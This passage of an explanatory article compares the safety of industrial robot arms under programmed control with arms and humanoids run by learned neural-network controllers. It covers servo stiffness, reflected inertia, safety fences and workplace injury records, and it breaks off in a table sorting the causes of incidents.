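# Safety of robots run by learned neural networks compared with programmed industrial arms

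## How programmed arms and learned controllers produce motion

Industrial robots are jointed machines that move tools or workpieces under computer control. Factories use them to weld, paint, assemble and carry parts, mostly where the work is repetitive or dangerous. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US workplace safety regulator's technical manual, lists four components: the manipulator, or arm; the control system that powers and directs it; the teach pendant, a hand-held programming device; and the end-effector, the gripper or other tool at the arm's tip. According to the chapter, workplaces worldwide had more than 2 million robots by the end of 2018.

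A programmed arm follows motions that an engineer specified in advance. Industrial arms have worked this way, behind fences, for most of their history. Manufacturers later added lighter arms for work near people, and most of those are also programmed. A learned controller, or policy, is a neural network trained to map sensor readings to motion commands. The largest of these are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence, a company that trains VLAs, opened its latest models to outside users in a beta programme that lets customers fine-tune a model on their own data and run it on their own robots.

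Either a programmed or a learned controller could run a workstation where an arm with 30 kg of moving mass takes parts from a bin, one at a time, and places them on a bench. A person works at the bench, often with their hands close to where the next part has to go. This is a collaborative application, a robot task designed so that people may share the space while the robot moves. Whether it is safe depends first on how the controller produces the arm's motion.

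### A pick by a programmed arm

Programming begins in manual mode, with a trained worker using the teach pendant to drive the arm to each position the task requires and store it. One pick needs about five points: above the bin, down at the part, up again, above the bench, and down where the gripper lets go. Villani, Pini and colleagues (2018), in *Survey on Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Settings*, similarly describe traditional programming as explicit instructions that specify the points the robot must pass through. Many newer arms make teaching easier by letting the worker pull the gripper through the motion by hand, but if the controller only stores and replays the positions, the result is still a program.

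The programmer then chooses how the arm moves between the points. In a joint move, every joint turns from its starting angle to its final angle, and all of them finish together. This is quick, but the gripper follows a curve that the programmer may not have expected. In a linear move, the gripper follows a straight line, and the controller continuously calculates the joint angles that keep it there (inverse kinematics). A careful programmer would use a linear move for the descent to the bench, so that the person sitting there can see which way the gripper is coming.

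The path does not yet specify timing, so the programmer sets a top speed and an acceleration, and the controller uses them to turn the path into a timed trajectory. In the simplest version, the arm accelerates at a constant rate, cruises at top speed, and decelerates at the same rate, so covering a distance d at top speed v and acceleration a takes d/v + v/a seconds. If the bench is 1 m from the bin, the move takes 1.25 seconds at a top speed of 1 m/s and an acceleration of 4 m/s². The controller converts this trajectory into target angles for each joint, typically one set every few milliseconds.

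An arm can't pick loose parts from a bin by repeating one fixed path, because no two parts lie in the same place. Usually, a camera locates a part and a rule shifts the taught grasp point by the measured offset. The arm's path then varies with the position of the part. The camera software may contain a neural network, but the arm is still a programmed arm as long as its motions follow from rules that an engineer wrote. According to OSHA, a robot's movements are predictable if the workpiece and the surroundings stay constant, but programs are often complex, and a rare movement can surprise a worker.

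So far the program has produced only a stream of target angles. The servo turns them into force. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, a survey of robot learning, describe it as a cascade of feedback loops, each of which sets the target for a faster loop beneath it: angle error becomes torque, torque becomes motor current, and the motor driver regulates the current. (Conventional industrial drives usually insert a velocity loop as well.) The plainest form of the outer loop is the proportional-derivative, or PD, loop:

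τ = Kp (qc − q) − Kd ω

Here τ is the torque at the joint, qc the commanded angle, q the measured angle and ω the joint's angular speed. The gain Kp works like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, while Kd works like a damper that resists motion and keeps the joint from overshooting.

For example, suppose a joint has a Kp of 6,400 newton-metres per radian and the gripper is 0.8 m from the joint's axis. If a person's hand holds the gripper 1 cm from its target, the joint is off by 0.0125 radians, the control loop commands 80 newton-metres, and the hand feels 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10 kg sack. The formula gives the same torque whatever causes the error. If the trajectory keeps advancing while the hand stays put, the error and the force both grow until something gives way or a limit stops the motor. Many industrial servos also add an integral term, which accumulates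 the error over time, so an obstructed arm pushes harder the longer the obstruction lasts.

### The same pick by a learned controller

A learned controller computes each motion afresh from sensor readings instead of moving to a stored point above the bin. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example, a vision-language-action model (VLA) built at Physical Intelligence. Its inputs are the robot's joint angles, a text prompt and up to four camera views, including one from each wrist, with up to six past frames per view. The prompt might tell the robot to take a part from the bin and put it on the bench. The network has about 5 billion parameters. About 4 billion are in a vision-language model that its developers had already trained on images and text, and 860 million are in an "action expert" that generates the movement by starting from random numbers and refining them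 in five steps.

The network outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands, all at once. A chunk in π0.7 has 50 steps. Most of the robots in the study run at 50 steps a second, so a chunk covers one second of motion. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps before it switches to a newer chunk, so it switches two or three times a second.

*From Pixels to Actions* (2026), which presents another VLA, lists everything a chunk contains. Each chunk has 30 steps. For each arm, a step holds seven target joint angles, six numbers for the gripper's shift and rotation, one value for the gripper's opening and twelve targets for a fingered hand. Each step also holds eight numbers for the robot's body. For one arm with a plain gripper, the joint angles and the gripper value alone come to 240 numbers per chunk. The joint targets are absolute angles rather than changes relative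 to the arm's current position. Zhang and Deng point out that with relative targets, if the arm lags or slips once, every later target shifts with it.

Learned controllers output actions in chunks because large networks are slow. According to Zhang and Deng, one pass through a VLA takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, while the joint servos need a new target at least every 20. A chunk lets the robot keep moving while the network computes the next one, but the robot acts on old images. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 to cope with a delay of up to 240 milliseconds, and the robot spends a further 0.3 or 0.5 seconds working through the steps it has. An arm moving at 1 m/s covers half a metre in half a second, and only the servo can react to a hand that enters its path in that time.

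The servo that carries out the network's output is an ordinary one. Ai and colleagues use what they call a simple PD controller on every robot. If the network outputs gripper positions instead of joint angles, inverse kinematics converts them first. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Opt2VLA*, where they run a VLA on Digit, a full-size humanoid. Zhang and Deng find that nearly all imitation-trained policies and VLAs output positions in this way, and that the conversion from position to torque appears in neither the network's inputs nor its output. A few policies command torques or forces instead.

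The layers of such a system run at very different speeds. In a π0.7 robot, the network computes a chunk two or three times a second, and the PD controller receives a target 50 times a second. Zhang and Deng give general figures of up to 1,000 cycles a second for the PD loop and a higher rate for the current loop. Humanoids often have a second learned layer between the network and the PD controller, because a robot on two legs has to keep its balance whatever its arms are doing. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes this arrangement as a vision-language layer over a learned whole-body controller. On Digit, Liu and colleagues' whole-body controller runs at 200 cycles a second and the PD loop beneath it at 2,000.

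Learned networks can also handle lower-level control than that. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid system with three networks. A slow network interprets the scene and the instruction. A second turns camera, touch and joint readings into joint targets 200 times a second. A third, with 10 million parameters, issues commands to the actuators 1,000 times a second and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. In one of the company's demonstrations, which is close to the running case, the robot picks small metal parts out of a cluttered box at Figure's factory.

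The programmed arm and the learned controller differ mainly in where the target angles come from, and much less in how the motors move to them. The source matters a good deal to whoever approves the workstation, because a programmed path exists before the shift starts and an engineer can replay it slowly and measure how close it passes to the bench. A learned controller generates its path only about a second before the arm follows it, so the engineer can't check that path in advance.

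### How a network acquires its motions

In imitation learning, the network learns to reproduce recorded behaviour. People operate robots by remote control, repeating a task many times, while the sensor readings and the operator's commands are recorded together. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the recorded commands as probable as possible given the recorded observations. People solve the same problem in different ways, which can make their behaviour hard to imitate. If half the operators swing left around an obstacle and half swing right, a network trained to minimise its average error may steer for the middle. This is one reason why π0.7 generates its chunks by refining random numbers, a method that can represent both routes. Recordings also include bad examples. Ai and colleagues kept failed and clumsy attempts in the training data but labelled them for speed, for quality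 on a scale of 1 to 5, and for mistakes. When the robot is in use, the prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. The choice of data can greatly affect performance. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Helix 2.5, which Figure presented in September as the successor to Helix 02, completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour.

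In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions, a formula scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. This requires no record of the right command. Liu and colleagues score their whole-body controller on a sum of four terms: how closely the robot follows the reference motion, how closely the contact force matches the requested force, how closely the joint torques match precomputed ones, and how smooth and regular the movement is. Because the network needs a great many attempts and the early ones are bad, this training mostly takes place in simulation. Figure trained the lowest network of Helix 02 in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments, with over 1,000 hours of human motion as the pattern to follow. Developers vary friction, delays, sensor noise and outside pushes between attempts so that the network does not depend on the quirks of one simulator.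 Developers also combine reinforcement learning with imitation. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 partly to imitate recordings of an earlier model that the company had improved by reinforcement learning.

Neither learning from demonstrations nor learning from a reward formula includes a rule about people unless somebody adds one. A demonstration shows how an operator moved, and a reward formula covers only the terms its author wrote down. If no operator demonstrated a pick with a hand on the bench, the training data contain no example of how to respond to one.

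### Stiffness, compliance and reflected inertia

How hard the arm pushes against that hand is a question about the body and the servo, and three quantities describe most of it.

Stiffness is the force needed to push the robot a given distance off its intended position, in newtons per metre (N/m). In the earlier example, the stiffness at the gripper is Kp divided by the square of the lever arm, or 6,400/0.8² = 10,000 N/m. Compliance is the inverse, the distance the robot gives way under a given force, in metres per newton. At 10,000 N/m, a push of 50 newtons moves the gripper 5 millimetres. At 500 N/m, the same push moves it 10 centimetres, which may be enough to free a trapped finger.

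Reflected inertia is the mass a person would feel if struck at a given point of the robot. It differs from the weight of the moving parts, chiefly because of the gears. If a motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint, the gearing multiplies the motor's inertia, as felt from outside, by 100², or 10,000. For example, a half-kilogram rotor with an inertia of 0.0002 kg·m² adds 2 kg·m² at the joint behind a 100:1 gearbox. That feels like an extra 3 kg at a point 0.8 m from the axis, and 12.5 kg at 0.4 m. Behind a 10:1 gearbox, the same rotor would add only about 30 grams at 0.8 m. The mass a hand would meet at the gripper therefore depends on the gearing, the arm's posture and the direction of the blow, and is not the 30 kg given in the running case.

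Under impedance control, a robot responds to a push like a chosen spring, damper and mass. *PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026) uses the standard law, in which the outside force F equals M times acceleration, plus D times velocity, plus K times displacement, all relative to a reference position. M is a virtual mass in kilograms, D a damping in newton-seconds per metre and K a stiffness in N/m, and an engineer can change all three in software. Zhang and Deng explain that the motors must deliver a commanded torque accurately, as those of the KUKA iiwa and the Franka arm do. Friction and reflected inertia in the gearboxes of conventional industrial arms make this difficult, but such an arm can still yield through admittance control, in which a sensor at the wrist measures force and the arm shifts its position target in response.

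### Two choices that people often confuse

A robot's motion can be programmed by an engineer or learned through training. This is separate from whether the robot holds its position or gives way when pushed, and all four combinations exist. Discussions of robot safety tend to confuse the two distinctions. The older fenced arms were programmed and rigid, while the newer humanoids are learned and look soft.

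| | Rigid: holds its path against a push | Yielding: gives way to a push |
|---|---|---|
| **Programmed** | FANUC R-2000iC, a large factory arm that repeats taught paths behind a fence | KUKA LBR iiwa, a collaborative arm that can follow taught points under impedance control |
| **Learned** | UR5e arms under π0.7, which sends them position targets (Ai and colleagues) | Unitree G1 humanoid under a network trained to give way at a set stiffness (SoftMimic) |

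The factory arm is rigid mostly for the sake of accuracy. *SoftMimic* (Margolis, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes purely position-controlled arms of this type as extremely stiff and warns of large, unpredictable forces when something blocks them. The iiwa can run the same program, a list of taught points, and still give way when pushed or blocked, because sensors in its joints measure torque and its controller can imitate a soft spring.

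The UR5e's maker sells it as a collaborative arm, and it stops when it detects too much force, but below that threshold it resists being pushed if it is tracking position targets. The UR5e arms are also much heavier than most of those in π0.7's training data, and they ran at 20 steps a second, so a 50-step chunk lasts 2.5 seconds. For the running case, a learned controller on an arm like this is perhaps the combination that needs the most thought, because it is the easiest to build. A factory can keep an arm it already owns and replace only the source of the position targets.

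The humanoid in the last cell yields because its developers trained it to. Margolis and colleagues compared their network with one trained in the usual way, to follow a reference motion as closely as possible. In simulation, the usual network held the standing robot's hands with a stiffness of about 550 N/m whatever the setting, while theirs followed the commanded stiffness over a wide range. They also argue that low gains in the PD loop do not guarantee a soft robot, contrary to a common assumption. A network that receives joint readings can move its target further away whenever the arm falls behind, which restores the force that the low gain removed. The calculation from Kp to stiffness given above assumes that the target does not change in response to the push. For a learned controller it is only a starting point, and someone has to measure the stiffness by pushing the real robot.

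The same arm can run under either a programmed or a learned controller. Cao and colleagues worked with an AUBO-i5, a small arm with a six-axis force sensor at the wrist. Their network proposes values for the controller's inertia, damping and stiffness (M, D and K), and separate software corrects them before the arm uses them. The paper compares this method with policies that command the arm's motion directly.

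A yielding robot can still be dangerous, depending on how it is used. Villani and colleagues write that traditional robots cannot interact safely with people and collaborative robots can, which implies that safety is a property of the robot. OSHA is more careful and applies the word "collaborative" to the application. It warns that even robots that look harmless, with payloads as low as 3 kg, can be used in very dangerous applications. For example, a soft arm can still cut someone's hand when it sets down a part with a sharp edge.

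## Why industrial arms are built to be rigid

A factory buys an arm to put a tool or part in the same place quickly, thousands of times a day. A rigid arm does this better than a yielding one. In *Stiffness Isn't Everything*, Pratt, Williamson and colleagues argue for softer drives, but they grant that designers had good reason to connect motor and load as stiffly as possible. A stiff connection makes position control more precise and stable, and it lets the control loop correct errors faster. *Series elastic actuators explained* (2026), an article in the trade publication Electronics360, likewise describes rigid drives as precise but notes that unexpected contact can cause dangerous spikes in force.

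### What rigidity buys

Repeatability is how closely an arm returns to a point it has visited before. For a taught program, it matters more than accuracy, which is how closely the arm reaches a point given in coordinates. If a worker teaches a position by driving the gripper there, a constant error of 2 mm does no harm, because the arm makes the same error every time.

*A benchmark problem for robust feedback control of a flexible manipulator* (Moberg, Öhr and Gunnarsson, 2007) gives an idea of the precision that industry expects. It invited engineers to design a controller for a model of the first axis of the IRB6600, a large arm made by ABB, where two of the three researchers worked. After a disturbance, the tool had to settle to within 0.1 mm of its target in under three seconds. At the tool's distance of 2.15 m from the axis, 0.1 mm is less than three thousandths of a degree at the joint.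 The four published solutions settled in between 0.55 and 2.13 seconds, depending on the disturbance.

Stiffness also affects how fast an arm can work. When an arm brakes, its momentum bends the structure, so the gripper overshoots and then vibrates. For this reason, according to *Enhanced stiffness modeling of manipulators with passive joints* (2011), stiffness determines the speed and acceleration a pick-and-place arm can use as it approaches its target.

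The arm in the running case has 30 kg of moving mass, and this rough estimate treats all of it as sitting at the gripper. Braking at 4 m/s², as in the earlier example, takes a force of 120 newtons. An arm with a stiffness of 300,000 N/m at the gripper bends by 0.4 mm under that force and vibrates at about 16 cycles a second. At 10,000 N/m, it bends by 12 mm and vibrates at about 3 cycles a second, so the vibration also takes longer to die away. To keep the bend down to 0.4 mm, the softer arm would have to accelerate and brake 30 times more gently, and the 1 m move from bin to bench would take about 5.5 seconds instead of 1.25.

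A rigid arm can also do without some sensors. If a fixture always holds the part in the same place and the arm always goes to the same point, the robot doesn't need to measure where the part is or how hard the gripper presses on it. But the arm must then be very accurate. Villani and De Schutter (2007) estimate in their handbook chapter *Force Control* that fitting two parts together by position alone requires accuracy about ten times finer than the parts' tolerance. For a tolerance of 0.5 mm, the arm would have to be accurate to within about 0.05 mm.

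### How rigid an arm really is

In *Methods for Experimentally Determining Stiffness of a Multi-Axis Machining Centre*, Røsjordet and Hovland (2019) pushed on several machines with a pneumatic cylinder and measured how far they deflected. One was an industrial robot with a payload of more than 150 kg and a milling spindle at its tip. Its stiffness was between 0.25 and 1.04 newtons per micrometre (250,000 to 1,040,000 N/m), depending on the arm's position and the direction of the push. That is 25 to 100 times the stiffness of the joint in the earlier servo example. A push of 100 newtons moves the tool by 0.1 to 0.4 mm.

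Røsjordet and Hovland also measured a computer-controlled milling machine that cost about as much as the robot. Its stiffness was 14.8 to 24.7 N/µm, so the same push moves its tool by only 4 to 7 micrometres. The comparison favours the robot, because they tracked the tool holder on the milling machine but only the spindle body on the robot, which leaves out any give in the robot's spindle bearings. Verl, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Robots in machining*, report similar figures, about 1 N/µm for industrial robots and up to 50 times as much for machine tools. They add that an arm's stiffness, unlike a machine tool's, changes with its pose.

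A robot arm is flexible by a machinist's standards. Kiefer (2023) names low stiffness and low natural frequency as obstacles to milling with robots. *The rise of robots in machining*, from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, describes robots as precise enough for furniture and plastics, where accuracy to within a millimetre is sufficient, and as well suited to polishing, where some flexibility avoids scratches.

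The same arm is practically rigid compared with a human body. *Safety Properties and Collision Behavior of Robotic Arms with Elastic Tendon Actuation* (Lens, von Stryk and Karguth, 2012) uses a stiffness of 10,000 N/m for the human neck. If an arm with a stiffness of 300,000 N/m presses on a neck, the neck accounts for about 97% of their combined deflection.

### How designers make an arm rigid

The simplest way to make an arm rigid is to use a lot of metal. *Dataset and Baseline for an Industrial Robot Identification Benchmark* (Weigand, Götz and colleagues, 2022) describes a KUKA KR300 that weighs 1,120 kg and can carry 300 kg. Thick links bend less than thin ones, but their extra mass makes the arm harder for the motors to accelerate and harder to stop in a collision.

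The motors need gears to move such links. Pratt and colleagues explain that most electric motors produce little torque for their size and deliver high power only at high speed, whereas an arm's joints turn slowly. The modelled axis of the IRB6600 has a gear ratio of 220, so the gearbox multiplies the motor's torque by 220, minus losses to friction.

The earlier gearbox example multiplied the motor's inertia by the square of the gear ratio, because the ratio counts twice. If the joint accelerates at α, the motor has to accelerate at 220α. For a rotor with inertia J, this takes a torque of 220Jα at the motor, which corresponds to 220 × 220Jα at the joint. With a gear ratio of n = 220:

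J at the joint = n² × J at the motor = 220² × 0.005 kg·m² = 242 kg·m²

The rotor inertia of 0.005 kg·m² comes from Moberg and colleagues. At the tool, 2.15 m from the axis, the rotor's geared-up inertia of 242 kg·m² feels like a mass of 242/2.15², or 52 kg. The links add about 2,030 kg·m², which feels like another 440 kg, so the motor contributes only about a tenth of the mass felt at the tool of this large arm. Small arms can also feel surprisingly heavy. Lens and colleagues cite an effective mass of 24.9 kg at the tip of the PUMA 560, an arm with a payload of about 2 kg. For a human arm, which can repeatedly handle about 6 kg, they cite an effective mass of 2.1 kg.

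A gear ratio of n also makes the servo n² times as stiff at the joint. If someone turns the joint by a small angle θ, the motor turns by nθ. The servo produces a torque proportional to nθ, and the gearbox multiplies that torque by n. With a ratio of 220, a servo that acts like a weak spring at the motor is 48,400 times as stiff at the joint. Røsjordet and Hovland locked their robot's brakes and repeated the pushes to measure how much the servo gave way. The stiffness rose by 15% at most. A servo under power therefore holds the joints almost as firmly as the brakes do, and most of the give is in the gearboxes and links.

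The design also uses high-gain position loops, but too much gain makes the arm oscillate. A stiffer transmission raises the frequency at which motor and load vibrate against each other, and Pratt and colleagues point out that this allows a faster loop without loss of stability. Weigand and colleagues fitted their KUKA arm with their own controller, which corrects the position 1,250 times a second and the motor current 20,000 times a second.

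The gearbox still limits what the control loop can correct. Moberg and colleagues' controllers measure only the motor's angle, so they can't directly measure twist between the motor and the tool. On the KUKA arm, Weigand and colleagues put the resulting error at 0.01 to 0.05 degrees, or 0.4 to 2.2 mm at its full reach of 2.5 m. They added a second set of angle sensors to the three main joints, on the far side of the gearbox.

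### What a blocked arm does

Suppose an arm moving along its programmed path traps someone against a post. A plain position controller has no input that represents a person. As in the earlier servo example, where a hand held the gripper, the target angles keep advancing and the torque rises with the error. The tool stays where it is, but the motor still turns a little, winding up the gearbox and links like a spring.

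According to Villani and De Schutter, when an obstacle blocks the tool, force builds up more easily if the obstacle is stiff and the position control is accurate. Until the motors reach their limit, the force is roughly the stiffness at the tool multiplied by how far the programmed position has moved past the point where the obstacle holds the tool.

An arm with a stiffness of 300,000 N/m is towards the lower end of Røsjordet and Hovland's measurements. If it meets an obstacle that doesn't give way, its tool pushes with 300 newtons when the programmed position is 1 mm past the obstacle's surface, and with 1,500 newtons at 5 mm.

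The torque limit then caps the force. In Moberg and colleagues' model, the motor can produce at most 20 newton-metres, which the gearbox raises to 4,400 newton-metres at the joint. At the tool, 2.15 m from the joint, this gives a force of about 2,050 newtons, the weight of roughly 200 kg. The arm reaches this force when the programmed position is 6.8 mm beyond where the tool is blocked. At 1 m/s, the programmed position covers that distance in 7 milliseconds, less than the 20 milliseconds between targets from a learned controller that sends 50 a second. The stiffness and the torque limit come from two different large arms, so these results give only the order of magnitude.

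The cap is higher closer to the joint, and at 1 m from the axis the same motor can push with 4,400 newtons. When the arm moves down, its weight can add to the force, and Lens and colleagues include both motor torque and gravity in their clamping forces. The cap applies only to a sustained push. In a collision at speed, the arm's momentum first produces a short peak of force. In simulations by Lens and colleagues, fuses that cut off the motor current of a lightweight arm removed the clamping force but did not lower this peak.

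The arm in the running case would be weaker than the IRB6600. If its shoulder joint can produce 400 newton-metres, the gripper is 0.8 m from the joint and the stiffness at the gripper is 100,000 N/m, the gripper can push with at most 500 newtons, and it reaches that force when it is 5 mm short of its commanded position. When it comes down on a hand that is flat on the bench, it presses with the weight of about 50 kg for as long as the program holds it there. Many controllers stop the arm when the position error passes a threshold, but a threshold chosen to detect a faulty motor may not protect a hand, because even a small error can produce a large force in a stiff arm.

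### The fence and what it made possible

The traditional solution was to accept these forces and keep people away from them. In 2018, Villani and colleagues wrote that robots in safety cages, far from human workers, were still the norm on factory floors. OSHA's diagram of a robot installation separates the space the arm could reach, the smaller space to which its limits restrict it, and the space it actually uses. A fence or other barrier surrounds the restricted space, and opening the gate typically trips a switch that stops the arm.

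Keeping people outside the fence suited the factory because engineers could make the arm as heavy, stiff and fast as the job required. They could also control what else was inside, using fixtures to hold the parts in known places and keeping the programmed path clear. But the arrangement was inflexible. Villani and colleagues describe traditional robots as poor at adapting to changes in production, and as profitable only for medium to large batches.

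A fence does not protect people who go inside it to teach or repair the arm. OSHA warns that a programmer may be in the restricted space while teaching the arm, where a mistake can cause an injury. Slow, predictable motion helps protect that person.

A fence protects people outside it because the arm cannot reach past it, whatever path the program specifies. It would protect them just as well from an arm run by a learned controller whose next motion nobody can predict, provided that opening the gate stops the motors and the fence also catches any part the gripper throws. Replacing the program with a neural network therefore adds little risk for people outside a sound fence, and most of the difficulty with learned controllers arises when the fence is removed.

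The workstation in the running example can't have a fence between the gripper and the bench, because the worker's hands have to be where the arm delivers the parts. A predictable path still helps, because the worker can get used to it. But a plain position-controlled arm will follow that path whether or not a hand is in the way, so the worker alone has to avoid collisions.

The rigid arm has a similar problem with misplaced parts. Suppose a part lies 5 mm above its programmed height because another part is underneath it. With the stiffness assumed above, the gripper presses on it with up to 500 newtons and may damage the part or itself. A camera can prevent this if it measures the part's height correctly. A learned controller may handle a wider range of misplaced parts, but if it sends position targets to the same stiff servo, a hand under the gripper still meets the same stiffness and torque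 limit.

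## How each kind of robot has hurt people

The first known robot-related death in the United States happened in 1979 at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. An arm that retrieved parts from storage struck and killed Robert Williams, a worker at the plant. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports that the robot kept working and that nobody found Williams for another 30 minutes. The paper mentions no malfunction, so apparently the arm made its intended motion while Williams was in the way, and nothing stopped it.

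Anyone planning the bench workstation has to list the ways the arm could hurt someone before choosing protections, and past injuries are a good place to start. The record for programmed robots covers several decades and more than a thousand injuries, while the record for robots with learned controllers consists of a few news reports and a lawsuit.

### Deaths and injuries from programmed robots

Official statistics don't record what controlled a robot, but factories hardly used learned controllers before 2020, so nearly all factory robots until then must have been programmed. Layne, a researcher at NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute, searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "cobot" and found 41 deaths from 1992 to 2017. The robot was fixed in place in 34 of the 41 deaths, and in 32 of the 41 it touched the victim while moving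 under its own power.

The injury codes suggest that crushing was more common than striking, although Layne's summary describes those 32 robots as striking people. Of the 41 deaths, 25 (61%) are coded as people caught in or compressed by running machinery, and only 5 as blows from an object or machine.

At least 24 of the victims (59%) died during maintenance. Of the 17 whose task was described, 12 were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Ten of the 41 descriptions mention a robot cell, cage or safety curtain, though the victim was not necessarily inside it. Layne treats these shares as lower bounds because many descriptions are short. Maintenance appears in 42% of the cases up to 2004 and 73% of the later ones, perhaps only because the later descriptions are fuller.

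Four deaths that NIOSH and its state partners investigated show how this can happen. In 1984, a worker entered the cell of a die-casting robot without shutting off the power, and the arm struck him. Another worker had climbed on top of a robot to look for tools when the injection-moulding machine it served began its automatic cycle. In a third case, something accidentally tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform hit the victim. The fourth victim was pulling debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted. All four machines still had power. The standard precaution is lockout, in which the worker switches off the energy supply and locks the switch so nobody can turn it back on.

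Severe nonfatal injuries show a similar pattern. US employers must report amputations and hospital admissions to OSHA. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents, which resulted in 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* notes that pinching and pinning were among the most common mechanisms of injury.

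Sanders and colleagues conclude that collision-avoidance systems need to detect individual extremities. In the running case, the system needs to detect a hand under the gripper. A sensor that only detects whether someone is at the bench would report a person all day.

*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved no more than a week off work. Contact with objects or equipment caused 623 of the injuries. Most of the others were falls or strains, for example from loading parts. Among the contact injuries, a robot or other object struck the worker in 301 cases, the worker bumped into something in 165, and equipment caught or squeezed the worker in 144.

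Being caught accounts for 23% of the contact injuries in Ohio but 83% of the contact deaths in Layne's study (25 of 30). The two studies use the same classification scheme but cover different places and periods. Blows seem to be more common than being caught and are mostly minor, but being caught seems much more likely to kill.

The Ohio data are less informative about fences. Suresh and colleagues counted 336 claims with uncaged robots and 150 with caged ones, but couldn't tell whether the robot was caged in the other 590. They also classed 76% of the claims as collaborative, a category that includes shared tasks such as welding and material handling. Many of the claims date from before light collaborative arms were widespread, so the 76% isn't evidence that those arms are dangerous.

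*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 robot accidents that injured operators across South Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. According to a summary by MSC Direct, an industrial supplier, robots trapped the worker in over half of cases and hit the worker in about a third.

### Humanoids at shows and in tests

Most of the reported injuries from newer robots involve humanoids made by Unitree, a Chinese company. To establish what was in control in each incident, it helps to identify both what chose the robot's movement (a script, a remote operator or a network) and what kept the robot upright. A learned network often keeps a humanoid upright, even when the movement comes from a script.

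The best-known case happened on 1 June 2026 at the Urumqi Botanical Garden in Xinjiang. A Unitree G1 was performing a martial arts routine for Children's Day (da Costa, *Robot Kicks Child In Stomach During Demo In China*). *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (The Online Citizen, 2026) describes video of the robot roundhouse-kicking a young boy in the stomach. The boy was not seriously injured, but his mother criticised the staff for responding slowly (NDTV, *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*).

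No source establishes whether the robot was scripted, remotely operated or autonomous. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* says the robot was probably a G1, lists both motion-control and teleoperation systems as possibly involved, and gives the cause of the kick as unknown. The Blaze, a US news outlet, notes that the robot slowly backed away afterwards and guesses that someone was controlling it. Most likely, an operator had started a prepared routine and the boy was within reach of one of its kicks. Nothing in the reports suggests that a neural network selected the kick. The reports do agree that the robot was kicking near children with no clear barrier between them.

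The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) describes a more serious injury in August, when a Unitree humanoid kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a martial arts show at a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei. She lost four teeth, and the museum's operator reached a settlement with her family. The entry calls the robot's behaviour "autonomous or semi-autonomous", but this text is AI-generated and gives no evidence about the controller.

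In December 2025, a Unitree G1 kicked an engineer while copying a person's movements (OECD, *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test*, 2025). The engineer was in pain but apparently not badly hurt. The source of the motion is clearer in this incident, since a person was choosing the movements and software was reproducing them. A robot that accurately copies a kick is working as intended, and the engineer was standing too close, though the OECD entry treats the kick as a malfunction.

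Two other cases may have involved real faults. In February 2025, a Unitree H1 lunged at a visitor who had held out a hand at a festival in Tianjin. The OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) attributes this to a programming or sensor error. In early 2026, a G1 lost its balance during a performance and injured a man's nose, according to Malayil's *Unitree G1 humanoid robot kicks child during public demonstration in China*. A learned balance controller could have been at fault in either case, but neither report identifies one.

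No one has shown that a learned controller produced the movement that hurt or threatened someone in any of these five incidents. The incidents are better evidence that organisers let people stand too close to strong machines.

### The lawsuit against Figure

On 21 November 2025, Robert Gruendel sued Figure, the company that makes the Helix networks, in a federal court in California. Gruendel was Figure's head of product safety, and he claims the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

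Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint at length. Gruendel alleges that he ran impact tests in July 2025 in which the robot moved at superhuman speed and hit with twenty times the force that causes pain. By his calculation, this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee beside it, and left a gash 1/4 inch (6 mm) deep in the steel door. He says that Figure had no formal system for reporting such incidents when he arrived, and later more or less abandoned a project to add an emergency stop button.

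Figure denies the claims. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. The suit was still pending in March 2026, according to AllMind's *Meet Figure AI*, which summarizes a CNBC report. No ruling appears to have followed.

Even if the allegations are true, not all of them concern the learned controller. The impact tests would show how hard the robot's body can hit, which matters whatever controls it. The punch to the refrigerator would be a wrong motion that a network might have produced. DDG, a law firm, describes Figure's robots as built around Helix, but it is unclear from published accounts of the complaint whether Helix was running at the time.

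### Sorting the causes

These cases have four main causes. Contact begins because a person is in the path of a correct motion or because the robot makes a wrong one. The injury gets worse if the robot doesn't stop or if it has trapped part of the person's body. A single accident can have several of them.

| Cause | Programmed robots | Humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the path of a correct motion | The worker looking for tools on top of a robot when its cycle began | The engineer beside a G1 that was copying movements; probably the boy in Xinjiang |
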